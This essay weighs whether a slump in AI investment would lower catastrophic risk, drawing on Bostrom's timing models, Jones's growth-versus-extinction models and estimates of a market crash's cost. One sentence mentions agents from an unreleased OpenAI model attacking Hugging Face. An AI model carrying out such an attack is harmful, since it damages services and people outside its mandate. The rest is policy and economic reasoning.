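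The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 years left, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. The real figure is less than a third of that, because most people alive are young or middle-aged. With a 20% risk and research that removes a tenth of it each year, lowering the death rate to 0.75% would lengthen the wait given by the formula from eight months to more than eleven years. That is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they grow older. But it suggests that even someone who cares only about people alive today could reasonably accept a delay of several years.

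Not all living people would gain from the same delay. The old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy, who can expect to survive a wait. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off also favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and are more likely to die soon.

### When the delay comes

Bostrom's advice is to develop advanced AI quickly and then delay deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after the first dangerous system exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and research removes only 5% of the risk a year until then. Once the system exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% a year again. If the risk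 starts at 50%, the best plan is to finish the system and wait 1.3 years before deploying it. If people could also skip the five years of development, that would be better still.

A slump in investment would do nearly the opposite. It would slow development, at the stage when, on this account, delay is least valuable, and a developer short of money would want to start selling the finished system as soon as possible.

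In Li Gan's race model, early delays are better than late ones, because an AI system already in use can do harm during a late pause. Bostrom assumes that a finished system does no harm while people hold it back. That assumption looks optimistic, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an unreleased OpenAI model. If it is wrong, a slump that delays dangerous systems is more useful than Bostrom's model implies.

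### If future generations count

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. His earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), considers the same trade-off from the point of view of everyone who might ever live. By its most cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies means at least ten trillion fewer potential lives, but extinction would prevent all future lives. Because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years on this view.

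The two papers are consistent. The final part of the older one already says that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because those people will die if the technology comes too late.

The mortality example changes in the same way when its assumptions do:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that would justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would end most deaths, and only living people count | 0.75 percentage points |
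| AI would add 20 years to the average life, and only living people count | 0.25 |
| AI would prevent one death in ten, and only living people count | 0.075 |
| AI would end most deaths, and 100 future people count for each living one | 0.007 |
| Everyone who could live over billions of years counts | 0.0000001 |

In the second row, a person who dies during the delay loses 20 years, while everyone loses 60 if humanity goes extinct. In the last two rows, extinction prevents future lives, while a year's delay hardly affects them. For someone who accepts the last row, the lost benefits of AI barely matter, and a slump is good if it lowers the risk of extinction at all, counting both yearly and one-time risks.

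The choice of whom to count is also what critics dislike most about the newer paper. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that survives and makes sense to them. Another critic points out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and finds that position abhorrent.

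Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse this way of counting as a complete ethical view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one and is worth examining separately. He also thinks governments come closer to it than to weighing all possible future people equally, since they spend far less on nuclear waste than on comforts for current citizens. A supportive commenter cites a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. None of this shows that people would accept extinction in exchange for long lives of their own. Most people seem to care somewhat about future generations, and in the table even a modest weight on future people makes the required cut very small.

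### Economic growth against extinction

AI could also make people much richer. The economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that would be worth. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises the growth of consumption to 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction for every year people use it. Society should carry on until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches

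growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is now about 6. It rises as people get richer. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value:

| γ | How long to use AI | Increase in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
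|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so people should accept a large risk to become very rich. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people who are already comfortable have little to gain. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit on the ratio falls to 5, below its current value, and people shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the model can show how the answer changes with the assumptions, but not what the answer is.

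Longer lives raise the risk worth accepting much more than wealth does. In a second model, society faces the extinction risk once, when it adopts AI. With γ at 2, it should accept a risk of at most 4.9% in exchange for growth of 10% a year, and at most 7.1% even for unlimited wealth. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%. So if γ is at least 2, the case for developing AI quickly depends mostly on its medical benefits, and it is weak if AI turns out to be better at writing software than at curing diseases.

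In this second model, the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI brings medical gains. Without them, it lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%. With them, it raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result is compatible with *Astronomical Waste* because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. A slump would probably delay AI by months or a few years, and people born centuries from now would get the longer lives either way.

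Jones's model also leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends the model to cover pauses. After a later correction to his code, pausing is the best option in some cases of the extended model.

### The human cost of a crash

Governments or developers could slow AI without causing a recession, but a stock market crash might harm the rest of the economy. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned that a fall as large as the dot-com crash could cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The losses would reach well beyond the rich, because about 62% of Americans own shares, including many people on modest incomes. In one week of a sell-off reported by Mint (2026), the companies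 in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value.

When people lose wealth, they spend less, and that puts others out of work. If American households cut their yearly spending by three cents for every dollar lost, a $20 trillion loss would remove $600 billion of spending, or about 2% of the American economy. Unemployment in the United States rose by more than two percentage points after the dot-com crash and by about five after the financial crisis of 2008. Each point is now about 1.7 million people. The 2008 crisis did more damage because banks failed, so the damage from a new crash would depend heavily on how much of the data-centre debt banks hold.

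Households might also have to pay for power plants that nobody needs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts American utilities' planned investment at $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, much of it for data centres. If the data centres close, utilities may ask regulators to let them recover the cost from all their customers.

The $20 trillion loss can be compared very roughly with extinction risk. The figure of $250,000 for a year of life comes from valuing the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million. If every American life is worth that much, the loss is equivalent to about a 0.6% chance that all Americans die. This exaggerates the cost because a fall in share prices destroys no buildings or skills and lets later buyers pay less. It also understates the cost by leaving out the misery of unemployment and all the harm to people in other countries.

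A crash could also increase the yearly risks. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied financial manias, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that another bailout of wealthy investors would probably deepen political polarisation. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes a recession, which may lead people to see the world as a fight over limited resources and so make conflict more likely. If a crash raised the chance of a catastrophic war by 0.1 percentage points a year for five years, it would add half a percentage point of risk, enough to cancel the reduction from a year's delay in the earlier example with a 5% AI risk.

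The labour economist Ron Hetrick, however, argued in the same *Bulletin* article that AI had deprived other industries of investment, and that society would benefit if the boom ended quickly. He may be right about the long run, but other industries would take time to hire the people who lost their jobs. A gradual decline in AI investment would give them that time and do much less damage than a crash.

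### Is the direction of the effect unknown?

Arguably, nobody knows whether a slump in AI investment would raise or lower catastrophic risk. It would give safety researchers more time but probably less money. Some work might move to more dangerous developers, though how much is very hard to measure. Voters might demand strict limits on AI, or politicians might decide that the danger was never real.

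When large effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can change whether the total risk rises or falls. Suppose a year's delay cuts the one-time risk by 2 percentage points, while displaced work adds back 0.8, weaker safety research another 0.8 and a more hostile world 0.3. The slump then lowers risk by 0.1 points. If displaced work adds back 1.1 instead of 0.8, the slump raises risk by 0.2 points. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely enough to rule out either result.

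But even if we're unsure whether the slump would raise or lower risk, one can be more likely than the other. Suppose someone thinks the delay cuts risk by 1 to 3 percentage points and the side effects add back 0.5 to 2.5. The ranges overlap, so the slump could raise or lower risk. If every value within each range is equally likely and the two are independent, the slump has a 72% chance of lowering risk, and on average it lowers risk by half a point.

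The size of each possible effect matters as well as its likelihood. A 72% chance of a small improvement would be a bad bet if the other 28% included a secret arms race that made extinction much more likely. Someone might also doubt the ranges and think that several quite different ones are equally defensible. If some of these imply that a slump would be better and others don't, that person has no good reason to pick either 72% or 50%.

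Even if the slump cut catastrophic risk by an average of half a percentage point, whether it was good overall would depend on how much future generations count. If only living people count and advanced AI would end most deaths, a year's delay would have to cut risk by 0.75 points to be justified, even before counting the harm from a crash. If future generations count even a little, half a point is many times more than needed.
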